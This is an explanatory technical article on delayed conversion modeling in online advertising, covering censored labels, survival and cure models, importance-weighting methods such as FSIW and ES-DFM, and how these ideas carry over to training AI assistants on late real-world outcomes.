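# Delayed conversion modeling in advertising and its lessons for training AI assistants on late feedback

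## How a conversion becomes a training label

Delayed conversion modeling is a branch of machine learning that grew out of online advertising, where companies that place ads want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase. They train their models on past clicks, but some people buy within minutes of clicking and others take weeks. If a recent click has no purchase attached to it, the person may never buy or may just not have bought yet, and the companies have to update the model before they can tell which. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) was the first well-known treatment of the problem, and it used traffic where purchases came up to a month after the ad. Developers of AI assistants now face a similar problem. Someone who asks for help with a job application can rate the answer immediately, but learns only weeks later whether it helped.

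A *conversion* is the action an advertiser wants from a user after a click, usually a purchase but sometimes a sign-up or a phone call. The *conversion rate*, or CVR, is the probability that a click leads to a conversion within a stated period.

### What the prediction is for

Websites sell much of their ad space in auctions that run while the page loads, so a bidder has a fraction of a second to decide what one showing of an ad (an *impression*) is worth. That value depends on how the advertiser pays. *Display advertising* (Safari, Altman and Loughin, 2017) explains that an advertiser may pay for each impression, for each click, or only when a user converts. Advertisers prefer to pay per conversion because it is the event closest to profit. This moves the risk to the company that places the ad, which pays for the space now and earns money only if a user buys something later.

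Suppose two hypothetical advertisers each pay $40 per sale. Of the people who see ad A, 1% click, and 5% of those clicks convert, so an impression is worth 0.01 × 0.05 × $40, or 2 cents. Ad B gets clicks from 2% of viewers, but only 1% of those clicks convert, so an impression is worth 0.8 cents, less than half as much despite twice the clicks. In *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, Gao and Yang (2022) similarly calculate the value of a single click as the conversion rate times the expected value of a conversion, assuming the two are independent. If a model predicts half the true conversion rate, the bid also falls by half, and the bidder loses auctions it should have won.

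### One click, from ad to label

Suppose a user sees an ad for running shoes on 1 March and clicks on it. The advertising platform creates a record with the time of the click, an identifier for it, and a set of *features*. Features are whatever the model may use for prediction, such as the campaign, the device, the hour, and what the platform knows about the user. On 12 March the user buys the shoes. Software on the shop's site reports the purchase to the platform, which has to match it to the click. In Gao and Yang's design, the platform stores incoming conversions under the click's identifier to make this lookup quick. The record now has a second timestamp, and the eleven days between the two are the conversion delay.

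When a user decides against the shoes, the platform receives no message. It assigns a negative label only when a deadline passes without a reported purchase. The deadline is the end of the *attribution window*, the period after a click or view during which the platform credits a conversion to that click or view. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) defines the final label as 1 if the conversion delay is no longer than the window and 0 otherwise. A 0 therefore covers both people who never bought anything and people who bought after the window closed.

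Until the window closes, a click's label depends on when it is read. In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) log each click's features, its time, the conversion time if there is one, the label so far, and the time elapsed since the click, which is the *observation age*. Once the observation age reaches the length of the window, the label so far is final. Before then, the final label of a click with no conversion is unknown. If a model is trained on 8 March, when the shoe click has an observation age of seven days, the click's label is 0. A week later, the label is 1.

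The length of the window is a business setting that varies by platform. In Google Ads, the default is 30 days after a click, three days after an engaged view of a video and one day after a mere view of an ad, according to Google's *About conversion windows*. Advertisers can set the window from 1 to 90 days, depending on the source of the conversions. Meta's *Ad Insights*, the reference page for its reporting interface, gives a default of seven days after a click and one day after a view. The shoe purchase on day 11 is therefore a positive example under Google's default and a negative one under Meta's.

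These settings affect bidding as well as reporting, because Google's automated bidding optimizes for the conversions counted within the advertiser's chosen window. A change to the window applies only from that day on, which can leave gaps in the labels. In Google's own example, an advertiser starts with a 30-day window, cuts it to 10 days on 7 March and widens it to 20 days on 16 March. A purchase on 13 March that follows an ad interaction on 1 March is never counted, even though the 12-day delay fits within both the original window and the final one.

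Platforms also change how they define an attributed conversion. According to *How Meta Ads Attribution Works in 2026*, a guide by the advertising trainer Jon Loomer, Meta's default click window was once 28 days. The guide also reports that in March 2026 Meta limited click-through credit to clicks on links, and moved likes, comments and other clicks to a separate category with a one-day window. Cutlip (2025), in *Ads Insights API Metric Availability Updates*, announced that Meta would stop reporting conversions in its 7-day and 28-day view windows from 12 January 2026. Anyone training on several years of this data should check that a positive label from 2024 means the same thing as one from this year. Under any definition, the window only assigns credit, so a user who would have bought the shoes without the ad still counts as a conversion.

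### The Criteo logs

Much of the research on conversion delay relies on one public dataset. Criteo, a company that personalizes display ads, put its conversion logs online in August 2014 alongside Chapelle's paper (Tien, 2014, *Criteo releases its first public dataset*). Each row records an ad that Criteo chose and a user clicked. The first two columns hold the click time and the conversion time, which is blank if no conversion followed. The next seventeen columns are features, eight integer and nine categorical. Criteo disclosed the meaning of only one, the campaign identifier.

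The logs contain 15.61 million clicks from 60 days of traffic, and 22.66% of them, about 3.5 million, converted within 30 days. The record of conversions runs to day 90, so even the last click has a full 30 days of follow-up. This makes the data useful for research because an experimenter can pick any date, hide every conversion after it, train a model on what was visible at the time, and then score the predictions against what happened.

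Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, measured how the delays are spread:

| Time since the click | Share of all conversions |
|---|---|
| Under one hour | 30% |
| More than one day | About half |
| More than two weeks | 13% |

The delays also follow a 24-hour cycle, since people tend to browse at particular times of day. The figure of 30% within the first hour is uncertain, because Gao and Yang cite 35% within the first 15 minutes for the same logs. Together, the two papers support only a rough estimate of about a third, perhaps more, in the first hour. The long tail matters more here, because a two-week wait would miss 13% of the 3.5 million purchases, or about 460,000.

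Conversion rates and delays vary between datasets, so the Criteo numbers should not be treated as typical. Li and colleagues, at the video company Kuaishou, also use an industrial dataset of 174.09 million clicks, of which 0.64% converted within 30 days, compared with roughly 25% at Criteo. In a newer set of Criteo logs, from its search product in the autumn of 2020, Gao and Yang found that 58.7% of conversions came in the first day and 20% after the first week. They used the newer logs because the originals were no longer publicly accessible at the old address, though Li and colleagues point to an archived copy of the page.

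### Recent labels are incomplete and complete labels are old

Statisticians call an outcome *censored* when observation ends before the outcome can be seen. A three-day-old click with no purchase shows only that any conversion will take more than three days. If the training program records a 0 anyway, it creates a *provisional negative*, an example labelled negative that may still turn positive.

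Provisional negatives push predictions in one direction only. A late conversion can make a true positive look negative, but nothing in the delay can make a true negative look positive. Li and colleagues put the relation as a product:

CVR measured at a given observation age = final CVR × share of eventual conversions that arrive by that age

In the Criteo data, about half of the conversions happen within one day of the click, so a model trained on labels collected at that point would estimate a conversion rate of around 11% instead of the true 22.66%.

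Yasui and colleagues plotted the delays of separate campaigns and found different averages and daily patterns, so doubling every prediction would not correct the shortfall for each ad. An early reading misses few conversions for a product people buy on impulse, but it misses most of them for one they consider for a fortnight, which makes that campaign look like a poor use of money. An 11% reading after one day could come from an ad where 11% of users buy at once and nobody buys later, or from one where 22% buy, half of them after the first day. Telling these cases apart requires information about the delays, which survival models use.

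The alternative is to wait until the labels are final, but the model then misses recent changes. Yasui and colleagues estimate that getting about 90% of labels right on the Criteo logs takes at least two weeks. They cite Chapelle's figure that 11.3% of traffic came from new campaigns, and a model that trains only on clicks more than two weeks old has no examples from a campaign that began last Monday. Seasons, special events and new products also shift the conversion rate in the meantime. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a fresh model and correct labels. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), published twelve years after Chapelle's paper, still starts from the same dilemma. A model that updates continuously must use either fresh labels that are incomplete or mature labels that are stale.

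Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses by labeling clicks early or by waiting by comparing it with an "oracle", a model that trains on recent clicks with their final labels already filled in. An oracle cannot run live because it requires future data, but it is easy to build from old logs. Li and colleagues trained a model on the Criteo clicks with labels read after one hour. Its log loss, a penalty for inaccurate probabilities, was 0.3996, against 0.3890 for the oracle. Gao and Yang used the 2020 logs to test a model that waited the full 30 days for its labels, and got 0.2876 against an oracle's 0.2783. Both models did worse than their oracles, but the datasets and models differ, so the similar gaps do not mean that labeling early and waiting reduce accuracy equally in general.

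Even small gaps like these are worth real money at this scale. Li and colleagues used a tenth of the traffic in Kuaishou's Kwai advertising system to test a model that handles delay better. Over eight days, revenue was 1.9% higher than with the existing model, which already corrected for delay in a simpler way.

### The same problem in an AI assistant

Developers train AI assistants partly on human feedback, but the usual procedure does not use late outcomes. The model first writes responses to many requests. Users or paid evaluators then give *immediate ratings*, either by scoring a response at the end of the conversation or by saying which of two responses they prefer. The developer uses these ratings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how a person would rate any given response, and then adjusts the assistant so that the reward model gives its responses higher scores.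 The assistant being trained is called the *policy*, because training treats it as a rule for choosing responses. The ratings arrive quickly and are complete, so there is little censoring, but they measure how good the advice seemed to someone who had not yet acted on it.

Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant on what happens after its conversations. In this invented example, the assistant helps 1,000 people with job applications on the same day. Eventually 200 of them get an interview, 100 of them within a week. If the developer reads the outcomes after that week, there are 100 successes and 900 failures, an interview rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%. Of the 900 failures, 800 are real and 100 are provisional negatives. So far the arithmetic is the same as for the shoes, with the interview replacing the purchase and the end of the conversation replacing the click.

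The chain of events behind the numbers is different:

| Step | Advertising | Job-application assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The user clicks on an ad | The assistant gives advice |
| User's action | The user buys, or does not | The user follows the advice, changes it or ignores it, and sends an application or does not |
| Outcome | The purchase itself | An employer offers an interview, or does not |
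| Report | The shop's software notifies the platform | Often none, unless the user comes back and mentions it |

In advertising, the outcome is the user's decision to buy. When an assistant helps with a job application, the user decides what to do with the advice, and then an employer who has never seen the conversation makes the final choice. One user submits the suggested cover letter word for word, another keeps a single sentence of it, and a third gets discouraged and never applies. If none of them gets an interview, all three get the same label, though only the first really tested the advice. A click record has no field for what the user did with the advice, because advertisers don't need one.

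The last row of the table poses the harder problem. A shop has good reason to report its sales, since the platform uses the reports to find it more customers, and software sends them automatically. The employer has no connection to the assistant, and the user, once invited to an interview, is busy preparing and may never return to the conversation. We know there were 200 interviews only because the example is made up. A real developer would see only some of them, and a longer attribution window would not add the ones that nobody reports.

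## Estimating who will convert and when

The chance that a provisional negative will still turn positive depends on its age and on how long buyers usually take to convert. Long before online advertising existed, statisticians worked on this kind of question in *survival analysis*, which began as the study of how long organisms live and how long machines run before they fail.

### Survival, hazard and people who never buy

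Let T be the time from a click to a purchase. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that T is longer than t, so that the purchase has still not happened at time t. The *hazard* h(t) is the rate of purchases at time t among people who have not bought yet. With f(t) as the probability density of T, Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, give the two relations that the rest of this section needs:

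h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

The simplest case is a constant hazard λ. The delay is then *exponential*, with survival function exp(−λt) and an average wait of 1/λ. With a hazard of 0.1 per day, roughly a tenth of the remaining people buy each day and the average wait is ten days.

Under a constant hazard, S(t) falls to zero, so everyone eventually buys. That assumption is reasonable for deaths, but 77% of the Criteo clicks had no conversion within 30 days. A single constant hazard can match that figure only if everyone buys after an average wait of 117 days. The model would predict that under 1% of clicks convert on the first day, but the actual share is about 11%.

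Medical statisticians face the same difficulty with treatments that cure some patients for good. Their answer dates from the 1940s, and Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give its standard form, the *mixture cure model*:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here p is the share of people who will eventually have the event, and Sᵤ is the survival function for that group. The other 1 − p are called "cured", which in advertising means they will never buy. As time passes, Sᵤ falls to zero and the overall survival curve levels off at 1 − p. Nobody observes which group a person is in, so the model estimates the size of each group rather than sorting individuals into them.

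### Chapelle's delayed feedback model

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* applied this idea to clicks, using each click's features, x, to estimate how likely it is to convert and how quickly. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1, gives p(x), the probability that the click ever converts. A second weighted sum, put through an exponential function to make the result positive, gives λ(x), the hazard among clicks that will convert. Clicks on an ad for socks might have a high λ and clicks on an ad for sofas a low one, whatever their conversion rates.

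To fit the two sets of weights, the trainer needs the probability of each record in the log. There are only two kinds of record. Take a click that converted after a delay of d. The user had to be someone who converts, which has probability p(x), and then had to wait for exactly d, which has density λ(x)exp(−λ(x)d). The record contributes the product:

p(x) λ(x) exp(−λ(x)d)

Now take a click with no conversion at observation age e. Either the user will never convert, with probability 1 − p(x), or the user will convert but needs longer than e, with probability p(x)exp(−λ(x)e). Both are possible, so the record contributes the sum:

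1 − p(x) + p(x) exp(−λ(x)e)

The likelihood of the whole log is the product of these contributions, and training searches for the weights that maximize it. At age zero the second expression equals 1 whatever the weights are, so a click that has just happened has no influence on the fit. As the click ages, the last term shrinks toward zero, leaving 1 − p(x), which is what an ordinary logistic regression uses for a negative example. A click without a purchase therefore becomes a negative gradually, and it does so sooner for products people usually buy soon after clicking, such as socks, than for products they take longer to buy, such as sofas.

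One way to maximise the likelihood is to follow its gradient and adjust both sets of weights together. Another is *expectation-maximisation*, or EM, which handles the unknown fate of each unconverted click as a hidden variable. Starting from a rough guess at the weights, it alternates between two steps:

1. For each unconverted click, calculate the probability that it will still convert: w = p exp(−λe) / (1 − p + p exp(−λe)).
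2. Refit the conversion model with label 1 for converted clicks and label w for the others. Refit the delay model too, counting each unconverted click as a fraction w of a buyer who has waited at least e.

The steps repeat until the likelihood stops improving. The platform then keeps only the conversion model, because the bid depends on whether a user will buy, not when. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) notes that the platform discards the delay model at this point, and objects that building and running it adds considerable cost and complexity to a production system.

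Chapelle tested the model on Criteo's traffic. *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption* (Yasui and Kato, 2020) reports that the test covered seven days, and that for each day the model trained on three weeks of clicks, just under 6 million. The delay model was effective on those logs and remained the standard baseline for years. Its assumption of exponential delays has held up poorly, but its split into a conversion part and a delay part has lasted better, and Li and colleagues still used it in 2026.

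### The interview example, worked through

In the invented job-application example, 200 of the 1,000 users eventually get an interview, half of them within a week. If the delays are exponential with rate λ, then exp(−7λ) = 0.5, so λ is about 0.099 per day and the average wait is about ten days.

On day seven the naive interview rate is 10%, and 100 of the 900 people without an interview will still get one, so each has a 100/900 = 11.1% chance. The formula for w gives the same number: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5). The chance shrinks as the silence goes on:

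| Days since the conversation | Naive interview rate | Chance for someone with no interview yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 7 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 14 | 15% | 5.9% |
| 28 | 19% | 1.5% |

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that the lack of a response so far is informative. For example, a user who has not converted by day seven is less likely to convert at all. In this example, the hazard is constant among people who will eventually convert, but it falls for the whole group because people who will never convert make up a growing share of those still waiting.

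The EM steps also work on these numbers, though slowly. Under the exponential assumption, the 100 people with early interviews waited 3.1 days on average. The procedure starts from that average wait and the naive 10% rate. The first pass estimates that about 10 of the 900 should still succeed, which raises the rate to 11.0%. The second pass raises it to 11.8%, and further passes eventually bring it to 20%.

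### A fast 10% or a slow 20%

That result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the delays. As with the ad whose rate was 11% after one day, a rate of 10% on day seven could mean a final success rate of 10% with no more interviews to come, 20% with half of them still to come, or 50% with four-fifths still to come. Statisticians call this a failure of *identification*, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data, so more data of the same kind cannot show which one is right.

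According to Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, cure models require observation to continue beyond the longest time that anyone in the susceptible group takes to have the event. If it stops sooner, we can't tell from the data whether the late censored cases are cured people or slow ones.

One way around the problem is to assume a formula for the delay. An exponential curve that falls slowly during the first week must keep falling slowly afterwards, so the observed part determines the unseen part. But the estimate then depends entirely on a small difference in the average wait. If the early interviews were spread evenly over the week, their average wait would be 3.5 days, and in the slow-20% case it is 3.1. An observed average of 3.3 days would give a success rate of 34%, and 2.9 days would give 15%. With 100 interviews, chance alone moves the average by about 0.2 days either way. More users would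 reduce this noise but would not correct a wrong formula. If employers rarely reply in the first two days, the average may exceed 3.5, and the best exponential fit is then a success rate of 100% with very long waits.

This has happened in medicine. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe how Othus and co-authors reanalyzed six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later follow-up. The early cure-model estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, and there was no way to predict in which direction.

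The safer remedy is to look at older cohorts. Suppose the developer has records of people who used the assistant three months ago, and half of their interviews came in the first week. Dividing this week's 10% by one half gives an estimate of 20%, without a formula for the delays. This assumes that today's users wait as long as the earlier ones did. Yasui and Kato call the assumption stationarity, meaning that for the same features and the same age, the chance that a label has turned positive does not change between periods. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) also makes an assumption about delays, treating their distribution as known.

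*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) calls for following cohorts until the survival curve of the susceptible group is close to zero. Nobody can observe that group separately, so analysts usually begin by plotting the share of everyone who is still without the event and looking for a plateau. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show this with a leukaemia trial. With over seven years of follow-up, the curve is flat for more than a year at the end. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling.

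They also describe a numerical check, RECeUS, by Selukar and Othus. It divides the estimated survival of the susceptible group at the end of follow-up by the survival of everyone, and accepts a cure model if the ratio is below 0.05 and the cured share is above 2.5%. In the interview example, the ratio at day seven is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, far above the limit. It would drop below 0.05 after about 32 days. These figures use the true delays, which a developer would have to estimate, and a fitted curve with the wrong tail could pass the check too early.

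Gaikwad recently proved bounds on how many examples a learner needs when some labels never arrive within the window, but the upper bounds assume that the learner already has the right probability for each missing label. The paper leaves open under what conditions those probabilities can be estimated from censored data.

### Delays that follow no simple formula

In the Criteo logs, half of conversions happen within a day of the click, and 13% happen after two weeks. An exponential delay with the same one-day median would leave only 0.006% after two weeks. Chapelle's model does better than this comparison suggests, because each click has its own λ and a mixture of fast and slow clicks has a longer tail than any one exponential. Even so, an exponential curve can't rise again after 24 hours, as the frequency of conversions does in the Criteo logs.

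Safari and colleagues found that the observed delays look closer to a Weibull distribution, which has one more parameter than the exponential and lets the hazard rate rise or fall steadily with time. According to *Personalized Interpolation* (2025), exponential and Weibull models both often miss complex delay patterns. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google likewise found that delays often fit no standard family of curves (*Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, 2021).

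Yoshikawa and Imai dropped the formula. Their model, NoDeF, places 10 to 30 evenly spaced points along the time axis and puts a smooth bump, a Gaussian kernel, at each one. The hazard is the sum of the bumps:

h(d; x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) k(tₗ, d)

Here tₗ is the position of a point, k is the bump around it, and αₗ(x) is the bump's height, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. Training can raise some bumps and lower others, so the hazard can have several peaks, and these can differ between users. The likelihood has the same structure as Chapelle's, but the survival function for this hazard replaces exp(−λe) for unconverted clicks, and hazard times survival replaces λexp(−λd) for conversions. EM works as before.

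On 200 artificial examples with delays clustered around three different times, the model recovered all three peaks. The authors also compared it on the Criteo logs with Chapelle's model and with a naive one that counts every unconverted click as negative. Lower log loss is better:

| Model | Log loss, all campaigns | Log loss, recent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.3571 | 0.2818 |
| Chapelle's model | 0.3450 | 0.3689 |
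| NoDeF | 0.3438 | 0.2575 |

For all campaigns, the difference between the two delay models is much smaller than the margins of 0.008 reported for each. The gap is larger for recent campaigns, where Chapelle's model did worse than ignoring delay altogether. But the test favours low predictions. Each training set covered three days of clicks, and test clicks were labelled negative if they had not converted by the end of the test period, a day or two later at most. A model that correctly expected a purchase in the second week would have scored worse for it. So the experiment is decent evidence that flexible delay curves fit short delays better, but it provides little evidence about long ones.

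Most later systems use a simpler method that divides time into bins. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) uses one bin per day, plus a last bin for everything later, and trains a network to give each bin a probability. Li and colleagues also use bins, but they predict the delay from a few stable features, such as the kind of conversion, the device and how the advertiser reports sales, and predict the conversion rate from all the features. This seems wise because only conversions have delays to learn from, and conversions are rare.

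The bins for conversion delay have to suit the business. Tejera Vicente and colleagues set the boundaries at 5, 10 and 20 minutes for two private customers whose longest delays were about 22 and 18 hours. For a Criteo dataset with delays of up to 12 days, their first bin covers the first day.

This flexibility doesn't help with identification and probably makes it harder. An exponential model extrapolates beyond the longest observed delay, whether or not the extrapolation is correct. Models built from bins or bumps provide no information about delays longer than any observed so far, so they depend even more on old cohorts.

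### A cheaper way to fit the model

The likelihood in Chapelle's model is not convex, which means that a search can get stuck at a solution that is not the best one. Safari and colleagues found that it often failed to converge on the Criteo data during the first two weeks, when few conversions had arrived. It was also slow. They proposed a shortcut that begins with the wrong answer and corrects it:

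1. Fit an ordinary logistic regression that counts every unconverted click as negative. This gives a naive rate for each click, which is too low.
2. Estimate the delay distribution, with a penalty that reduces the bias caused by heavy censoring.
3. Find the conversion model that would produce those naive rates once the delays have hidden some of the conversions.

For clicks with the same features and age, the last step is to divide the naive conversion rate by the share of conversions that arrive by that age. In the interview example, half of interviews arrive by day seven, so dividing the naive 10% by 0.5 gives 20%. With many features and ages, the division becomes a set of equations that standard regression software can solve.

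With about 100 coefficients, the naive regression took 5 seconds on average, the corrected version 121 seconds and Chapelle's model 2,546 seconds. A simulation of about 8,500 clicks, based on one real campaign, then compared the estimates with known true rates. When the simulated delays were exponential, Chapelle's model had the smallest bias, as expected when its assumptions hold, and the naive rate was still about five percentage points too low after two months. When the delays followed a Weibull distribution, Chapelle's model stayed biased, while the bias of the corrected estimate nearly disappeared over time even though it still assumed exponential delays.

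The correction is less reliable early on. In the first month, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only about 88% of the time. It also requires knowing the share of conversions that have already arrived, so it doesn't help an advertiser with only one week of data.

### Fitting the model to an assistant's outcomes

A developer could run any of these methods unchanged, using conversations instead of clicks and interviews instead of purchases. But the output would be meaningful only under three assumptions, which are usually tolerable in advertising.

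The likelihood allows for only two reasons why a user has reported no success: the user will never succeed, or has not succeeded yet. An assistant's user may also have succeeded without reporting it. If only half of the users who get an interview report it, the developer would eventually hear of 100 interviews from the 1,000 users, and the model would estimate a success rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%. The curve would still flatten and pass every check described above, because the model cannot distinguish users who failed from those who succeeded but didn't report it.

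Unequal reporting can make the worse of two styles of advice look better. Suppose one style leads to interviews for 20% of users, and half of those who get interviews report them. Its measured rate is 10%. Another style leads to interviews for 15% of users, 80% of whom report them, so its measured rate is 12%, and the developer would train the assistant towards the worse style. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (2025) deals with events that have happened but have not been reported yet. Its approach would suit cases where a user comes back three weeks later and mentions the interview. For users who never come back, the developer needs a separate estimate of the reporting rate, perhaps from asking a random sample of silent users, which works only if those who answer resemble those who don't.

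Survival models also assume that, among people with the same features, the time when observation ends is independent of the outcome. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (2022) applies this assumption to both whether the event will ever happen and how long it takes. Ad logs mostly meet it, because a click made seven days before training is observed for seven days regardless of what the buyer plans to do.

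With an assistant, observation may end when the user leaves, and people often leave because of how things turned out. Someone who has found a job no longer needs help with applications, and neither does someone who has given up. (The assistant's own behaviour can also drive people away, which a later section covers.) In the earlier example, 900 people had no interview by day seven, and 100 of them will still get one. If 450 of the 900 keep using the assistant and 20 of these report an interview, the other 80 interviews go to people who have left. A survival model that treats the leavers as ordinary censored cases would apply the 4.4% rate of those who stayed to all 900, and predict 40 late interviews instead of 100. Checking every user's outcome on a fixed date avoids this error, but the developer has to find a way to reach the people who left.

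Delay patterns must be stable too, at least once the features are taken into account. They are not entirely stable in advertising, where Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and colleagues list changes over time among the main difficulties. For the job-application assistant, delays depend on employers. Suppose hiring slows in December, so that 40% of interviews arrive in the first week instead of half. The advice is as good as before and 20% of users will still get an interview, but only 8% have one by day seven. The developer divides by the old share of one half, gets 16%, and concludes that the assistant has got worse. A new version that really was worse could produce the same 8%, and the developer could tell the two cases apart only by waiting for the later interviews.

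An assistant also handles many kinds of task. A user can test a bug fix within minutes, while a job application takes weeks and a change of diet may take months to show results. Including the type of task as a feature lets the model fit a separate delay curve for each type, but rarer types will have few reported outcomes to fit it to.

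## Training before labels are final

A survival model uses the current age and label of every click, so the platform has to keep old records and return to them each time it trains. Many advertising systems instead train continuously on a stream of clicks, adjusting the model slightly after each one without returning to earlier ones. The model learns from whatever label a click has at that moment, so the platform has to decide how long to wait before training on it.

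One option is to wait until the window closes before training. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a system that predicts how long a viewer will watch a particular streamer over the following days. The system updates its model daily, but a day's data enters training only after the window has closed for all of it. Another option is to train immediately and count every click as a negative until a conversion arrives. Much of the research studies a compromise in which the system waits a short time, often less than an hour, uses the label as it stands, and corrects for conversions that arrive later.

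Most of these corrections use *importance weights*, factors on the training examples that make a biased sample stand in for the true distribution. For examples with the same features:

weight of a label = true share of that label / its share in the training data

In the job-application example, labels read after a week show 100 positives and 900 negatives, but 100 of those negatives will later become positives. A correction works if it recovers the true success rate of 20% from these early labels.

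### Every example starts as a negative

In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena and colleagues at Twitter trained their model immediately, without waiting for final labels. They were predicting clicks on video ads, and clicks usually come much sooner than purchases. They found that even a five-minute delay in updating the model could seriously harm its performance.

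In their system, every ad enters the stream as a negative as soon as a user sees it. If the user clicks later, the same example enters again as a positive, and the first copy stays in. With the job applications, the stream would hold 1,000 negatives and 200 positives, a positive rate of 16.7%. The correct weights are 1 + p for positives and (1 − p)(1 + p) for negatives, where p is the true rate. With p = 0.2, the weights are 1.2 and 0.96, which give weighted totals of 240 positives and 960 negatives, a positive rate of 20%.

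The weights depend on p, the rate the model is supposed to learn. Ktena and colleagues use the model's current prediction in place of p and hold it fixed while they compute each update. They prove that the updates still always point towards the true rate. Suppose the true rate is 20% and the model predicts 10%. The weights are then 1.1 for positives and 0.99 for negatives, and the weighted stream has a rate of 18.2%. Once the model predicts 18.2%, the new weights bring the stream's rate to 19.6%.

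They also tested a simpler version, which trains on the uncorrected stream and corrects the prediction afterwards. If b is the rate in the stream, the true rate is b/(1 − b). With b at 0.167, that is 0.167/0.833, or 20% again.

In a one-week live test, weighting raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% compared with the same network trained without a correction, and the conversion formula raised it by 54%. The test did not account for advertisers' budgets when choosing ads, so the gains in normal operation could be smaller.

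### Weights without duplicates

Yasui and colleagues use each click only once, with its current label, and call their method feedback shift importance weighting (FSIW). A positive gets the weight 1/s, where s is the share of eventual conversions that arrive by the click's age. A negative gets the probability that it is a real negative. In the interview example, s is one half after a week, so each of the 100 early successes counts twice, and each of the 900 negatives counts as 800/900, or 0.889. The weighted totals are 200 successes and 800 negatives.

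Yasui and colleagues estimate both weights from data using a *counterfactual deadline*. Suppose today is 30 June. The trainer pretends that the data ended on 31 May, discards all later clicks, and gives the remaining clicks the labels they had on that day. The conversions in June then show which of those labels were wrong. One model estimates how likely a click that eventually converts is to have done so by a given age, and a second estimates how likely an unconverted click is to remain unconverted. Like survival analysis, this method relies on older cohorts, but it replaces the delay curve with a classifier, which can pick up daily cycles or differences between campaigns.

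Wang and colleagues object that weights can only amplify positives already in the data. If a new campaign has 50 clicks and no conversions yet, there are no positives to amplify, and the model still trains only on negatives from that campaign, though with lower weights.

### A short wait, then duplicates

*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents ES-DFM, a method that holds each click back for a short, chosen time and then trains on its label. If a conversion arrives after that, the method adds a duplicate of the click, labeled as a positive.

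The weights come from counting the examples in the stream. For clicks with the same features, p is the true conversion rate and L is the share of conversions that arrive after the wait.

1. When the wait ends, the share of positives is p(1 − L). The share of negatives is (1 − p) + pL, where pL is the provisional negatives that will convert later.
2. The late conversions enter as duplicates and add pL to the positives, which brings them to p. The negatives stay as they were, and the total grows from 1 to 1 + pL.
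3. In the finished stream, the share of positives is therefore p/(1 + pL), and the share of negatives is (1 − p + pL)/(1 + pL).
4. Dividing the true shares by these gives the weights:

positive: 1 + pL

negative: (1 + pL) × r, where r = (1 − p)/(1 − p + pL)

The quantity r is the share of observed negatives that are real. In the interview example, p is 0.2 and L is 0.5, so pL is 0.1 and r is 0.8/0.9, or 0.889. The stream holds 900 negatives and 200 positives, so 18.2% of its examples are positive. The weights are 0.978 for negatives and 1.1 for positives. These give weighted totals of 880 and 220, which makes the weighted positive rate 20%, equal to p.

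For each click, ES-DFM estimates the probability pL that the click will return as a late positive and the probability r that an observed negative is real. Yang and colleagues train a classifier for each probability on a second stream, delayed long enough (for example, 30 days) for its labels to be final. Because pL and r are probabilities, no weight can exceed 2. FSIW has no such limit. If only 5% of conversions have arrived, each of them counts 20 times.

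Yang and colleagues tested the methods by replaying the Criteo logs hour by hour. FSIW had a log loss of 0.4099, worse than the 0.4047 of a model trained on unweighted examples. They attribute this to FSIW never receiving the late conversions. ES-DFM reached 0.3924, and an oracle 0.3868. In a seven-day live test at the shopping site Taobao, ES-DFM raised the conversion rate by 0.7% and the value of sales by 1.8% over the best existing method.

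### When the estimated share of real negatives is wrong

The factor 1 + pL appears in both weights, so it cancels out of the predicted rate, and an error in estimating it does little harm. An error in r does not cancel. Yang and colleagues show that with an estimate r̂ in place of r, the prediction settles at:

p / (p + (1 − p + pL) × r̂)

In the interview example, the prediction is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9r̂). If the classifier treats every negative as real, r̂ is 1 and the prediction is 18.2%, the same as without weights. If it estimates the share of negatives that are real as 0.8 instead of 0.889, it overcorrects and the prediction is 21.7%.

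A longer wait reduces the error because it leaves fewer provisional negatives to misjudge. If r̂ stays at 1, the prediction is 16.7% with no wait, 18.2% after a week and 19.8% after four weeks. The error is also smaller when conversions are rare. At Kuaishou, where 0.64% of clicks convert, a stream with duplicates and no weights would underestimate the rate by less than 1% of its value, even if every conversion were late.

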